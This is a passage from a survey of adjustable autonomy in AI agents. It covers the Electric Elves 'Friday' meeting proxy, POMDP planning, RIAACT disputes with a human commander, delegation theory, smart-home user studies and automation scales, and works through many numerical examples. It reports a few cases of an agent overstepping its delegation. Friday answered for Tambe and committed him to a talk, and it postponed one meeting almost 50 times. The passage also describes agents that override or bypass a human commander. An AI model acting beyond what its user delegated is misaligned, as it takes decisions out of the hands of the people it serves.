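Suppose that asking has a penalty of 2, including the interruption and the wait. Friday should then ask if the penalty for a delay is between 0.8 and 5.6, and otherwise decide alone. When a delay has no penalty, her answer helps only if she is not coming, because it spares the others a pointless wait. When the penalty is too high to consider a delay, her answer helps only if she will be on time, because without it Friday would tell the others to start without her. In the middle range, her answer also determines whether a delay is worth its penalty.

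The peak in the real MDP was small. On Scerri and colleagues' chart, the number of states in which Friday asks the user stays between about 48 and 68 out of 2,800, or roughly 2 percent. This count is also a poor measure of how often Friday interrupts a user, because Friday passes through some states every day and may never reach others.

Varying the penalty for keeping the others waiting produced a similar peak for a somewhat different reason. When the penalty is low, Friday's own decisions are good enough. When it is very high, Friday acts on its own even though its decisions may be poor, because it cannot risk a slow reply. Raising the penalty also led to more delays, but only for meetings that Friday had already delayed twice. A third delay normally carries a very high penalty of its own, so it becomes worthwhile only when the penalty for keeping people waiting is even higher.

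Scerri and colleagues also varied the average reply time and the penalty for sending a message. Friday asked its user in more states when the penalty was low and replies were quick, and it stopped asking altogether if replies were slow enough. For each penalty, the number of states in which it asked stayed fairly level and then dropped sharply around a particular reply time. They attribute the drop to the gap in quality between Friday's decisions and its user's, which often fell within a narrow range. Once the expected harm from waiting exceeds that gap, asking stops being worthwhile in many states at once.

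The policy was much less stable when they varied the weight on the value of the meeting without the user. This weight affects both how good each announcement is and how well Friday chooses between them, so a small change could alter the policy in many states. Friday's setting of 0.25 was in a stable region, as were its settings for the other two weights. Scerri and colleagues warn that the settings for a different application might not be in a stable region.

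The stability around the chosen values means that changing the rescheduling penalty from 2 to 2.2 made little difference, but it does not show that 2 was right for the people in the group. A user who hates having meetings moved might have wanted a much higher penalty, which would make Friday delay less and more often tell the others to start without her. A policy is optimal only for the weights it is given, and the group published no test of whether the weights matched users' preferences. Chalupsky and colleagues planned to extend Friday's learning to suit individual users better.

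## Uncertain sensing, large teams and conflicting decisions, 2003 to 2009

Each Friday ignored other proxies' plans and the other questions waiting for its user. Scerri and colleagues noted at the end of their 2002 article that their model also had no way for a person to contribute to a decision without taking it over completely, or for an agent to decide provisionally and let the user reverse the decision later.

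Reversible decisions would help most when people are slow to reply. In the office example, the proxy's decision is worth 15 and the user's is worth 50. Suppose the proxy announces its choice at once, the user has 15 minutes to overturn it, and overturning it reduces the value to the team by 5. Even if every reply overturns the proxy's choice, this strategy is worth 43.2 when the user replies in five minutes on average, slightly less than the 44.8 from asking first with the best timeout. When the user takes an hour on average, it is worth 21.3, compared with 16.6 for asking first, because colleagues can act on the provisional decision while they wait. The strategy only works if colleagues can still change their plans, which is harder once they have gone home.

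### Faulty sensing and changing behaviour

Daily use of Electric Elves exposed two further problems, which members of the group later described. Friday relied on keyboard activity to tell whether a user was at her desk, so it treated a user who was reading on paper as absent. The MDP then prescribed an action suited to a state the user was not in. Users' constraints gave little protection against this error. A user might forbid Friday to act alone when she was in her office at meeting time, but the constraint had no effect if Friday located her elsewhere.

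Friday's behaviour could also change without warning after a small shift in the probabilities it had learned from experience. In an earlier example, the user had a 30 percent chance of being on time, 50 percent of being late and 20 percent of not coming. Delaying the meeting was worth 10.2 and announcing that she was not coming was worth 10. If a few missed meetings shift the last two chances to 45 and 25 percent, delaying is worth only 9.5, and Friday starts telling her colleagues to begin without her. This may be better for the team, but the user finds that Friday no longer holds meetings for her as it used to. The reward function had no term for how well she could predict Friday's behaviour.

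### Planning with uncertain observations

An agent that can't be sure of the current state can use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This adds observations to the MDP, along with the probability O(s′, a, o) of seeing observation o after action a has led to state s′. Since the agent doesn't know the state, it keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

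b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o)

T is the transition probability, and the sum is over all the states the agent might have been in. Dividing by Pr(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user was known to be at her desk five minutes ago, has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any five minutes, and doesn't return once she has left. When she is at her desk, the keyboard is silent 40 percent of the time. When she is out, it is always silent. If the keyboard is silent now, the chance that she is out is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 38 percent. After a second silent reading five minutes later it is 72 percent, and after a third it is 90 percent. Friday's MDP would have had to treat her as either at her desk or out. A POMDP policy can choose different actions at 38 percent and 90 percent, and it can include actions whose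 only benefit is information, such as asking her where she is.

The calculation still goes wrong when the user reads on paper. It counts each observation of a silent keyboard as new evidence that she is away, but someone who reads for an hour leaves the keyboard silent for the whole hour. The designers would have to add "at her desk, reading" as a separate state, because a POMDP handles only the kinds of error they thought of.

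The value of a belief has the same form as the value of a state in an MDP, with the expected reward now averaged over the states the agent might be in:

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + β Σ Pr(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

Here β discounts later rewards. Beliefs vary continuously, so the agent can't store a value for each one, but it can store plans. A plan specifies what to do now and what to do next after each possible observation. With two states, a plan's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them, as with the options in Horvitz's LookOut example. The best plan at any belief is the one with the highest line there. A solver can drop a plan whose line is never highest, as LookOut could drop the version of asking that was too annoying to be best at any probability.

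With more states the lines become planes, and the solver has to run a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, to check whether a plan is best anywhere. With three actions, five possible observations and ten plans kept for the remaining steps, there are 3 × 10⁵, or 300,000, candidate plans for the step before. The fastest exact solvers prune in stages to avoid listing them all, but pruning still takes a lot of computation.

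### What the belief bounds leave out

Much of that computation is for beliefs the agent could never hold. Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005), in *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, restricted it to the beliefs that are reachable at each step. In the keyboard example, the chance that the user is out can't exceed 38 percent after one reading, whatever the reading is. At that step, the solver can therefore discard any plan that is best only when she is more than 60 percent likely to be out. After two readings the limit is 72 percent, so such a plan may be needed. In this example, the method saves less computation as the agent looks further ahead, because the user has had more time to leave.

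In other tasks, a solver can rule out more states. Varakantham's (2007) doctoral thesis under Tambe, *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, describes an assistant that monitors a group's work before a deadline, such as the writing of a paper. The example has five levels of progress, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%, and five decision points. At each point the agent can wait, ask the user how far she has got, or give the task to someone else. Its reading of her progress may be one level too high. If she has finished at most 25% by the first point and can advance at most one level per step, she can't have finished 75% by the second point or everything by the third. The solver then has to consider only two levels at the first point, three at the second and four at the third, while an ordinary solver would consider all five every time.

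Varakantham and his colleagues tightened the limits in two further ways. The first puts an upper bound on the probability of each reachable state, as in the keyboard example. The bound is harder to find when there are many states, because each new probability is a ratio and the previous belief can lie anywhere within its limits. They found it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a maximum under constraints, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The second way allows the reachable beliefs to form several separate regions, so that the solver doesn't plan for the gaps between them.

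For any belief the agent can actually reach, the resulting plan is still as good as the one the full computation would find. Varakantham and colleagues added the bounds to two of the fastest exact solvers and reported order-of-magnitude speed-ups on personal-assistant problems involving meeting rescheduling and task allocation. The bounds apply to problems with a fixed number of steps, and Varakantham left their use on open-ended problems for later work.

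A tenfold speed-up is valuable for a problem that takes an hour to solve, but if each extra step of lookahead multiplies the work by ten, it allows only one more step in the same time. The speed-ups also measure only computing time, so they don't show how much better an office assistant's decisions would be than those of an MDP with a separate state for reading.

Approximation, the obvious alternative, fits badly with what users wanted from Friday. Point-based value iteration, a popular method, finds the best plans for a sample of beliefs and extends them to the rest. Its maximum error is (Rmax − Rmin) × ε / (1 − γ)², where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible rewards, ε is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in the sample, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 50, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε of 0.1, the bound is 500, which equals the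 full range of total discounted rewards the agent could earn. If a user forbids an action and the designer represents this as an infinitely negative reward, as Varakantham does, there is no bound.

His own approximate method sets the permitted loss in advance and discards any plan that improves on the plans it keeps by no more than that amount. It can be combined with the belief bounds. The group had already combined an exact speed-up with an approximate one in Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2006), *Implementation Techniques for Solving POMDPs in Personal Assistant Agents*.

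### Several agents, one person's attention

In principle, a distributed POMDP can handle other agents' plans, a gap in the work of Scerri and colleagues. Each agent acts on its own observations, and a planner chooses all the agents' policies together to maximise the team's reward. This takes far more computation than planning for one agent. One method that Varakantham builds on reduces the computation by improving one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, until no such change helps.

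This method can settle on a poor arrangement. Suppose two proxies have to agree on a new meeting time. The team gains 5 if both choose 3:15, 8 if both choose 3:30, and nothing if they differ. If both start at 3:15, neither proxy can improve the result by changing alone, so the method stops there.

Work on larger teams mostly avoided joint planning of this kind. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) had a few people supervise a large number of uncrewed aircraft. They treated each piece of coordination as an explicit role for a person or program, so that software could consider whether a human would do it better. For each decision, a mobile software agent carried a transfer-of-control strategy around the group. It could go to a person, wait for an answer, and make the decision itself if none came. In the notation for Friday's strategies this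 is eA, or a longer sequence if the agent visits more than one person. The aircraft keep flying while a question is unanswered, so the strategy's guarantee of a decision matters at least as much as it did for meetings. The paper reports only initial results.

The harder problem with many aircraft is the operator's attention. In Friday's model, each user had a fixed reply rate, but in a team the rate depends on how many other questions are waiting. In an invented example, one operator takes a minute on average to answer a question, and each aircraft raises one every 20 minutes on average. If questions arrive at random and her answering times follow the exponential curve used earlier, the average time from question to answer is 1 / (1 − n/20) minutes, where n is the number of aircraft. The last column applies the decision values and wait costs of the office example.

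| Aircraft | Average reply time | Value of asking, with the best timeout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 49.3 |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 44.8 |
| 18 | 10 minutes | 34.7 |
| 19 | 20 minutes | 24.4 |

At 20 aircraft the queue grows without limit. The real decline would be gentler, because agents that reach their timeout withdraw their questions and shorten the queue. But each aircraft that asks still delays all the others, and it does not count that delay when deciding whether to ask. With 19 aircraft, asking is worth 24.4 to each and deciding alone is worth 14.7, so all of them ask. If nine decided alone, the other ten would get answers worth 49.3, and the average over all 19 would rise to about 33. The team therefore needs a rule for which questions go to the operator, and choosing those where her judgement adds most would raise the average further.

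Experiments with people support giving them help of this kind. Crandall and colleagues drew on four experiments in which 80 subjects managed several robots. The results suggested that the team benefited from aids for directing a person's attention, autonomy that adapts to circumstances, and summarised information. In an experiment by Hardin and Goodrich, a supervisor and a group of searching agents did better when they set the level of autonomy jointly than when either set it alone, whatever the supervisor's expertise or workload. Hardin and Goodrich use "adjustable autonomy" only for the case where the supervisor decides, a much narrower meaning than in the work on Friday.

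### DEFACTO and the commander's advice

Tambe's group moved from office settings to emergency response with DEFACTO, a simulator in which a person acting as incident commander works with software agents that drive fire engines. A three-dimensional view of the city was meant to let the commander see the situation as if at the scene. Transfer-of-control strategies now applied to the whole team. The agents could hand the allocation of engines to the commander, keep it, or pass it back and forth, and in extreme circumstances they could leave the commander out.

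That last option would have made little sense for Friday, whose user nearly always had better information about whether she would come. In DEFACTO, where the commander's advice sometimes lowered the team's performance, Schurr and colleagues concluded that a team cannot blindly accept or reject human input. The queue in the aircraft example suggests one reason the advice could hurt performance. An allocation that was right when the commander began considering it may be wrong by the time she finishes, and more engines mean more allocations waiting.

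### Disputing a decision before the deadline

RIAACT, which Schurr and colleagues published in 2008, lets agents dispute a decision. Earlier strategies ended as soon as someone decided. In RIAACT, a decision by the human or the agents is consistent if the other side accepts it and inconsistent if the other side objects. Agents object to a human decision when they expect it to reduce the team's reward substantially. If they lack the information to judge, they treat the decision as consistent.

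The model has seven states: the agents have control, the human has control, one of the two has made a decision that is either consistent or inconsistent (four states), or the task is finished. There are four actions. Whoever has control can transfer it or make a decision. The team can then execute the decision, or first try to resolve a disagreement. Resolving an inconsistent decision takes time and turns it into a consistent one with a higher reward. The paper does not specify how the two sides reach agreement, and a team could use any method. If execution isn't complete by the deadline, the team gets no reward.

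Such a model takes a lot of computation because it must represent time. Friday's meeting MDP had 2,800 states mostly because it divided time finely, and coarser steps might skip the moment when the best action changes. Schurr and colleagues used a time-dependent MDP, in which each state has a curve for each action showing that action's value at every moment before the deadline. The best action changes where the highest curves cross. An action's duration can follow any probability distribution.

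In a test problem, agents needed about half a second on average for each action, while a human took about three seconds to decide. When the human had control, the computed policy let them decide if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, and otherwise passed the decision to the agents, which were faster but less accurate. When the agents had control, they passed it to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remained.

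The paper measures rewards as buildings saved out of a possible ten. An agent decision is worth 6 if consistent and 5 if not. A human decision is listed as worth 6 if consistent and 7.5 if not, but these two figures must be reversed, since otherwise resolving a dispute would lower the reward. Executing a disputed agent decision immediately yields 5 almost for certain, while resolving it first yields 6 if there is time. The team should therefore resolve the dispute first when the chance of finishing before the deadline is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent.

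If resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five, and carrying out the decision takes another half second, the team needs a little over 14 seconds for resolving it to be worthwhile. The figure in the paper is 14.8 seconds. With less time, the team does better to carry out a decision that one side considers mistaken.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the method in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated human who had just made a decision the agents objected to. The fires would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds, and the objection was useful half the time. They compared RIAACT with always accepting the human's decision and with always rejecting it, over 50 runs for each of five distributions of the time needed to resolve the disagreement. RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, but its advantage shrank as resolving the disagreement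 took longer. The table also gives the chance of resolving it within 8.7 seconds under each distribution.

| Resolving time: mean and standard deviation, in seconds | Chance of finishing in 8.7 seconds |
| --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 | almost 100% |
| 6 and 4 | 75% |
| 9 and 5 | 48% |
| 12 and 6 | 29% |
| 12 and 2 | 5% |

The result in the last row is hard to explain. RIAACT still beat both fixed rules there, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). But when resolving a disagreement has a 5 percent chance of finishing, it is worthwhile only if the disputed decision is worth less than a twentieth of the resolved one. Otherwise RIAACT should execute the decision immediately, as "always accept" does, and the two should score the same. Either the human's disputed decisions were nearly worthless in the simulator or something outside the published model helped RIAACT.

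A simulated human also can't grow tired of objections. In the model, a dispute takes up only the team's time, but a real commander would have to give it attention. RIAACT builds a separate model for each team decision, so it doesn't account for the other decisions waiting for her. Modeling decisions separately also keeps coordination among the agents simple. The agents commit jointly to the plan, and the first to detect a conflict commits the whole team to resolving it, so several agents don't raise the same objection.

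In the 2008 version, a team also can't abandon an action once it has started. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe removed this limitation in 2009 with a version that allows interruption at any moment. With the numbers above, a disputed human decision is worth 6 as it stands and 7.5 once resolved, 8.7 seconds are left, and resolving the dispute takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. Executing at once is worth 6. Trying to resolve the dispute without the option to stop is worth about 3.3, because the deadline will probably pass first. If the team can stop with 1.5 seconds left and execute the original decision, the attempt is worth about 6.3. The option to stop makes raising the objection slightly better than executing at once, just as a timeout made it worthwhile for Friday to ask.

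## Other accounts of shared control: delegation, policies and interdependence

RIAACT's agents object to a commander's decision when they expect it to lower the team's reward. Their calculation does not include whether the commander gave them the right to object. While Tambe's group studied when control should change hands, other researchers studied what a person delegates and whether "who has control?" is the right question.

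### Delegation and the kinds of help

Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, treat autonomy as a relation between two parties. In their *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), a client relies on a contractor to carry out part of the client's plan, and the contractor has some degree of autonomy from the client for that task. The contractor's autonomy grows if the client specifies the task less fully, makes fewer of the decisions, or does less of the checking.

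"Postpone the meeting to 3:15" is a close delegation, which leaves only the execution open. "Make sure nobody has to wait for me" is an open delegation, which fixes only the result. People often have to delegate openly. The researcher hurrying back to her 3 pm meeting can't see who is in the room, so she can't specify the best plan for her proxy. Even "delay it if necessary" is open, since the proxy has to judge when a delay is necessary.

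Someone also has to check whether a decision worked, and strategy notation doesn't represent this. The client can do the checking or leave it to the contractor, a third party or nobody. For example, nobody seems to have been checking when a Friday agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times.

A useful contractor sometimes departs from its instructions, and Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the ways it can do so. In each of the table's invented examples, a user has asked her proxy to postpone the 3 pm meeting to 3:15.

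| Kind of help | What the contractor does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | Postpones the meeting to 3:15 |
| Over-help | More than the client delegated, within the client's plan | Postpones it and books the room for the extra time |
| Critical help | Achieves the result the client wanted by other means | Starts on time, with the user joining by phone |
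| Critical over-help | Changes the means and also does more | Has her join by phone and sends the others her notes |
| Hyper-critical help | Drops the request to serve an interest the client overlooked | Cancels, because she has forgotten a hospital appointment at 3:30 |

Two of Friday's errors were opposites in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, although they did not write about Friday themselves. The run of five-minute delays was literal help, because Friday gave its user exactly what she usually asked for. Critical help, such as one long delay or starting without her, would have served everyone better. The unwanted presentation was over-help. Tambe had left Friday only the job of passing on his answer, but when he didn't reply, Friday answered for him.

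The Markov decision process would probably have avoided both errors, so the delegation account is not needed to explain why they were bad decisions, but it does give a reason to object to good ones. If Friday had volunteered Tambe for a talk that he turned out to enjoy, the team would have gained, but he might still have been annoyed. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider a contractor entitled to take an initiative when both sides know that the client won't oppose it or be astonished by it. Tambe knew about the five-minute limit, so he had arguably entitled Friday to decide about a meeting that was about to start, but it is much harder to argue that he had entitled it to commit him to a talk.

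A designer could add a penalty to the reward function for acting outside the delegation, but Friday's states contained no record of what its user had delegated. Some delegations also involve no agreement. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, one party counts on something that the other will do anyway. The user who found that Friday had stopped holding meetings for her was relying on it in this way, and Friday could not detect that.

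A larger gap in the delegation account is that it gives no method for choosing among the kinds of help. The 1999 paper also leaves to future work how levels of delegation should change over time. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, identified more of the things that can vary, including how strong the delegation is and how freely either side may reopen the negotiation. In their theory, the contractor can widen its own autonomy or narrow it, for instance because it lacks knowledge. Friday narrowed its autonomy by asking its user and widened it by taking the decision back. Hardin and Goodrich's experiment also supports letting both sides adjust autonomy, since their supervisor and searching agents did best when they set it jointly.

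Falcone's group later tested critical help on museum visitors. In *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome each took two virtual tours on a screen, guided by a small humanoid robot called Nao. Visitors first told the robot their favourite artistic period, the periods they disliked and how much crowding they could tolerate. For the literal tour, Nao picked the most relevant works from the visitor's favourite period. For the critical tour, it could include important works from other periods and tried to avoid crowded rooms, which the program simulated by adding noise to the pictures and sound. The order of the tours varied between visitors.

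Visitors were about 9 percent less satisfied with the robot's choices on the critical tour than on the literal one. After controlling for that difference, they rated the critical tour itself about 12 percent higher. This adjustment overstates the benefit of critical help, because visitors who were less satisfied with the robot's choices also tended to rate the tour lower. If the literal tour's average on the question about the robot was around 4 out of 5, their lower satisfaction would cancel roughly half of the gain.

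The gain was clear only among visitors who had the critical tour first. A slight preference for whichever tour came first would produce this pattern by adding to the gain in one group and hiding it in the other. The robot's lower rating is also open to question, because visitors rated its choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had described, and the literal tour matched those habits by design. They may have been reporting an obvious mismatch rather than resentment of the robot's initiative.

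The visitors had little to lose from a disappointing tour, and no colleagues were waiting for them. *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) studied a situation a little closer to Friday's position between its user and a team. In the pilot study, with 26 participants, Nao weighed the visitor's interests against the aims of the museum's curators.

### Sharing a decision by votes

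Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, at the University of Texas at Austin, defined an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which other agents stay out of its decisions about how to pursue that goal (Barber and Martin, 2002, *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*). Their definition does not refer to a client. A thermostat is autonomous in keeping a room at a set temperature but not in choosing the temperature. Others can also influence an agent by changing its surroundings or its beliefs, but Barber and Martin do not count this as the main dimension of autonomy. By their definition, a user reduces her proxy's autonomy by texting "delay the meeting" but not by texting "stuck in traffic".

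Their decision-making frameworks specify, for each goal, who makes the decisions and who must carry them out. The group represented control as votes, so if a user has three votes and her proxy has one, the proxy has a quarter of the control. Agents with equal votes decide by consensus, and an agent with no votes takes orders. The agents can change the allocation while running, which the group called dynamic adaptive autonomy. Barber, Goel and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sensible Agents* (2000), using a system meant for uncertain, fast-changing settings.

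Voting lets several parties contribute to one decision, which the strategies for Friday could not represent. Suppose three colleagues each have an 80 percent chance of being right about whether to move a meeting, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6 percent of the time. If each colleague takes five minutes on average to reply and the proxy asks all three at once, it has two matching answers after 5.8 minutes on average. Asking one colleague takes 5 minutes on average and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. The majority's advantage shrinks if the colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, and the proxy has to interrupt three people instead of one.

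With only two voters, the share of votes can be a misleading measure of control. If a user has three votes and her proxy has one, she always wins a yes-or-no question settled by a count, just as she would with all four. The proxy's vote matters only if the two negotiate or a third voter takes part.

With little change, the integral model can treat a panel of voters as one more possible decider, with its own decision quality and distribution of reply times. The agent can set a timeout for the panel as for any other decider, but the votes alone do not provide that timing.

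The evidence for changing the allocation comes from simulations. Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, started from contingency theory, which holds that the best way to organise a group of people depends on circumstances. They found that no single decision-making framework was best for their agents in every situation. Agents that adapted their framework as conditions changed could outperform agents that kept one framework or switched at random. This agrees with Scerri and colleagues' conclusion that no transfer-of-control strategy is always best, but Martin and Barber tested only one multi-agent system and did not measure how people would fare.

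Martin and Barber's agents could also change more than the Fridays, whose teamwork model, STEAM, could change who held a role but not the roles themselves. Agents with adaptive frameworks can stop waiting for orders when communications fail and eventually take the initiative. This is much like Friday's timeout, though the two groups arrived at it from different starting points.

### Rules that people state in advance

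Another approach is for people to tell the agent beforehand what it may do on its own. According to Ball and Callaghan (2012), in *Explorations of Autonomy*, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues adjust an agent's autonomy by changing its permissions, its obligations, the actions open to it or its capabilities. For Friday, this could mean withdrawing its permission to cancel meetings, obliging it to report every delay, limiting the number of delays, or taking away its GPS receiver. Karen Myers and David Morley, at SRI International, let a supervisor state two kinds of requirement. A permission requirement, such as "Ask me before you cancel on the director", means the agent needs approval before it takes a certain kind of action. A consultation requirement, such as "Let me pick the new time", means it leaves a certain kind of choice to the supervisor.

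Such rules are attractive mainly because people can predict what the agent will do. Friday's learned behaviour could drift, but a rule to ask before cancelling has the same effect every month. The rule also protects the user if the agent's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a proxy considers cancelling 100 meetings a year. It estimates a 99 percent chance that its user would agree in 90 cases, and a 60 percent chance in the other ten. A wrong cancellation loses 50 units of utility and a question loses 2. If the proxy compares expected utilities, it asks only in the ten doubtful cases, and its expected loss is 90 × 0.01 × 50 + 10 × 2 = 65 units. Asking every time would lose 200. But the expected loss is 65 only if the 99 percent estimate is accurate. If the user would disagree with more than 4 percent of those 90 cancellations, asking every time would lose less.

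This calculation assumes that the user always answers promptly. A permission requirement without a fallback is the strategy e, which left Friday's colleagues waiting in a meeting room, so people who write such rules have to specify what the agent should do if nobody replies. The constraints that Electric Elves users placed on their Fridays were a compromise between the two approaches, since the agents still used the utility calculation for any decision the constraints did not settle.

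### How much autonomy people want

Matthew Ball and Victor Callaghan, at the University of Essex, asked people which decisions they would give up in a "smart home" that automates its lights, heating and other systems. The 159 respondents in Ball and Callaghan (2011), *Perceptions of Autonomy*, watched a video about four ways of managing such a home. The user does everything in the first, and the agent does everything in the second. In the third, the user writes the rules with suggestions from the agent. In the fourth, the agent proposes rules that take effect only once the user confirms them. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each way for each system.

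| System | User alone | User, with agent's suggestions | Agent, with user's confirmation | Agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | 13 | 29 | 36 | 20 |
| Heating | 13 | 30 | 39 | 16 |
| Entertainment | 28 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| Security | 13 | 29 | 33 | 24 |
| Energy use and similar services | 3 | 28 | 39 | 28 |

For every system, more than 60 percent chose one of the two mixed arrangements. People kept more control over entertainment, which depends on taste and mood, than over heating. This supports adjusting autonomy for each decision, as Friday did, rather than using a single setting for the whole machine.

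Earlier in the same survey, respondents had rated the arrangement in which the user does everything highest. More than 80 percent called it useful or very useful, compared with about 60 percent for full autonomy. But when they considered particular systems, they chose it least often. Ball and Callaghan take the reversal as a sign that opinions about unfamiliar technology are unstable. The form of the questions may explain some of it, since a person can think programming her own home is useful and still prefer not to do it. The sample also leaned towards young, educated computer users. About two-thirds were under 36, and 70 percent had a university qualification.

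In a follow-up trial, 20 people used a working system in a two-bedroom test flat. Callaghan (2013), in *Intelligent Environments*, reports that three-quarters of them had never heard of smart homes. The participants completed three short tasks, such as making rules for the curtains, lights, air conditioning and television, and could set the agent's autonomy separately for each. They generally kept control of the television and let the agent control the air conditioning.

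Many participants liked the setting in which the agent proposes a rule and the user confirms it, because the agent "put it in writing first". The designers implemented this setting by limiting how confident the agent can become in a rule without the user's approval. In their example, a rule needs a confidence of 0.9 to take effect. The agent's confidence rises each time it sees the user repeat an action, but only up to 0.75, and the user's approval raises it the rest of the way.

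Some participants weighed the risk of a mistake against the convenience, much as Horvitz's LookOut did. They didn't mind an agent getting the temperature slightly wrong, but they worried about curtains opening at an awkward moment. Other reasons fit a utility calculation less easily. Several people would turn the agent down when guests came, partly so that it didn't learn from the guests' behaviour. One felt that computers in control of a living space were "taking our humanity", and making the agent more accurate would not answer that objection.

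A utility function can include a value for being in control, but somebody has to know that the value exists and how large it is. These studies show that many people value control. They give weaker evidence of how much, because no participant lived with the system long enough to get used to it or tired of it. The Finnish Morphome project, which Ball and Callaghan summarise, did put automatic technology into people's homes. Its participants were happy to delegate lighting and the morning alarm, but did not want to delegate going to bed because it varies too much from night to night.

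### What happens to the person

Many of the concerns in the Essex trial match those in a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The paper is best known for its ten-level scale of automation, adapted from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1, the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person.

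Friday's dialogue box showed a proposed remedy and waited for the user's answer, which is level 5. The five-minute limit moved it to level 6, because the remedy then went ahead if the user didn't answer. The scale does not specify how much time the person should get to veto an action, though that alone can determine whether a level 6 system is good or bad. The integral model does give a time, which in the earlier examples was 14.5 minutes for a user at her workstation and 2.9 days for a presentation.

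Parasuraman and colleagues also applied the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Friday could thus be highly automated in tracking its user but much less so in deciding what to do about her absence. According to Ball and Callaghan, Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how automation affects the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then how reliable it is and how serious its mistakes would be.

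Expected utility handles the last two well. The model for Friday could not represent the others, because in it the quality of the user's decision did not depend on what the agent had been doing. In practice, a person who has left a series of decisions to a machine may not know the current situation when the machine passes one back to her.

In the office example, asking the user is worth 44.8 with the best timeout. Suppose she has lost track of the project after a month in which the proxy handled everything. The value of her decision falls from 50 to 30, and her average reply time rises from five minutes to ten because she has to catch up first. The best timeout is then 9.4 minutes, and asking is worth 21.3, compared with 14.7 if the proxy decides at once. If the proxy isn't updated to reflect these changes, it still waits 14.5 minutes, and asking is worth 18.5.

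A richer decision model could include the user's awareness in its states, and the proxy could then ask some questions just to keep her informed. If it had 20 routine decisions to make during the month and each question carried a penalty of 2, asking about four of them would carry a total penalty of 8. This would be well worthwhile if it prevented the whole loss of 23.5. However, it is hard to measure how quickly awareness fades. Many participants in the Essex trial expected to know less about what was happening at home under full autonomy, although few worried about losing skills. These were predictions, and the trial did not measure how well anyone took over.

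### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues went further and questioned whether design should start with dividing up control. In their coactive design method, published in 2014, the designer starts by working out how team members depend on each other. This dependence is hard if the task fails without the other party's contribution, and soft if the contribution is optional but improves the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi had made a similar distinction in 1999 between delegating out of necessity and delegating out of preference. Their *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) extended the analysis to networks of people and machines that rely on one another.

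Coactive design requires team members to be able to observe each other's status and intentions, predict each other's actions, and direct each other, whoever has control. Even when the proxy will decide what to do about the 3 pm meeting, its user benefits from seeing that it plans to postpone the meeting at 3:05, and the proxy benefits from a hint about where she is.

The hint is a soft dependence, and its value can be calculated from the earlier example, in which a full answer from the user raised the value of Friday's decision from 10.2 to 13.3. The user had an 80 percent chance of coming, on time or late. Suppose she taps a button marked "on my way" only if she is coming, without saying when. If she taps it, Friday postpones the meeting, which is worth 13 on average. Otherwise, Friday tells the others to start without her, which is worth 10. The expected value is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 10 = 12.4,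 so the tap provides about 70 percent of the gain from a full answer, and Friday keeps control of the decision throughout.

Decision theory can therefore put a value on interdependence, but only after a designer has thought of the button. Friday's model had no action for requesting a hint, though its location sensors were a partial substitute.

Crandall and colleagues' experiments on managing several robots offer some indirect support for the coactive approach, since summarised information and aids for directing attention appeared to help the teams. The experiments do not show whether a designer who starts from interdependence builds a better team than one who starts from the allocation of control. Testing that would require comparing two systems, one built by each method, for the same task and the same people.

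## Requested takeovers and learned deferral, 2015 to 2024

A driver who has been reading while her car drives itself needs time to catch up before she can decide well, as did the user who left a month of decisions to her proxy. On a fast road, the driver may have only seconds. Planning researchers began studying this problem in the 2010s, when cars that could drive themselves on some roads still needed a person for the others. In the same years, machine-learning researchers began asking whether a program could learn from examples which cases to leave to a person.

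### A driver who may not be watching the road

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defined a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach its goal. Some of these systems plan without any information about what people might do. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's plan may not account for its owner carrying it to the next floor. Others include human actions in their plans, along with the chance that those actions come late or go wrong. Zilberstein calls a system that plans with human actions "strong" if it always stays in a safe state while waiting for a person to act, and "weak" if it might not. He assumes that the person will eventually respond, but not necessarily in time.

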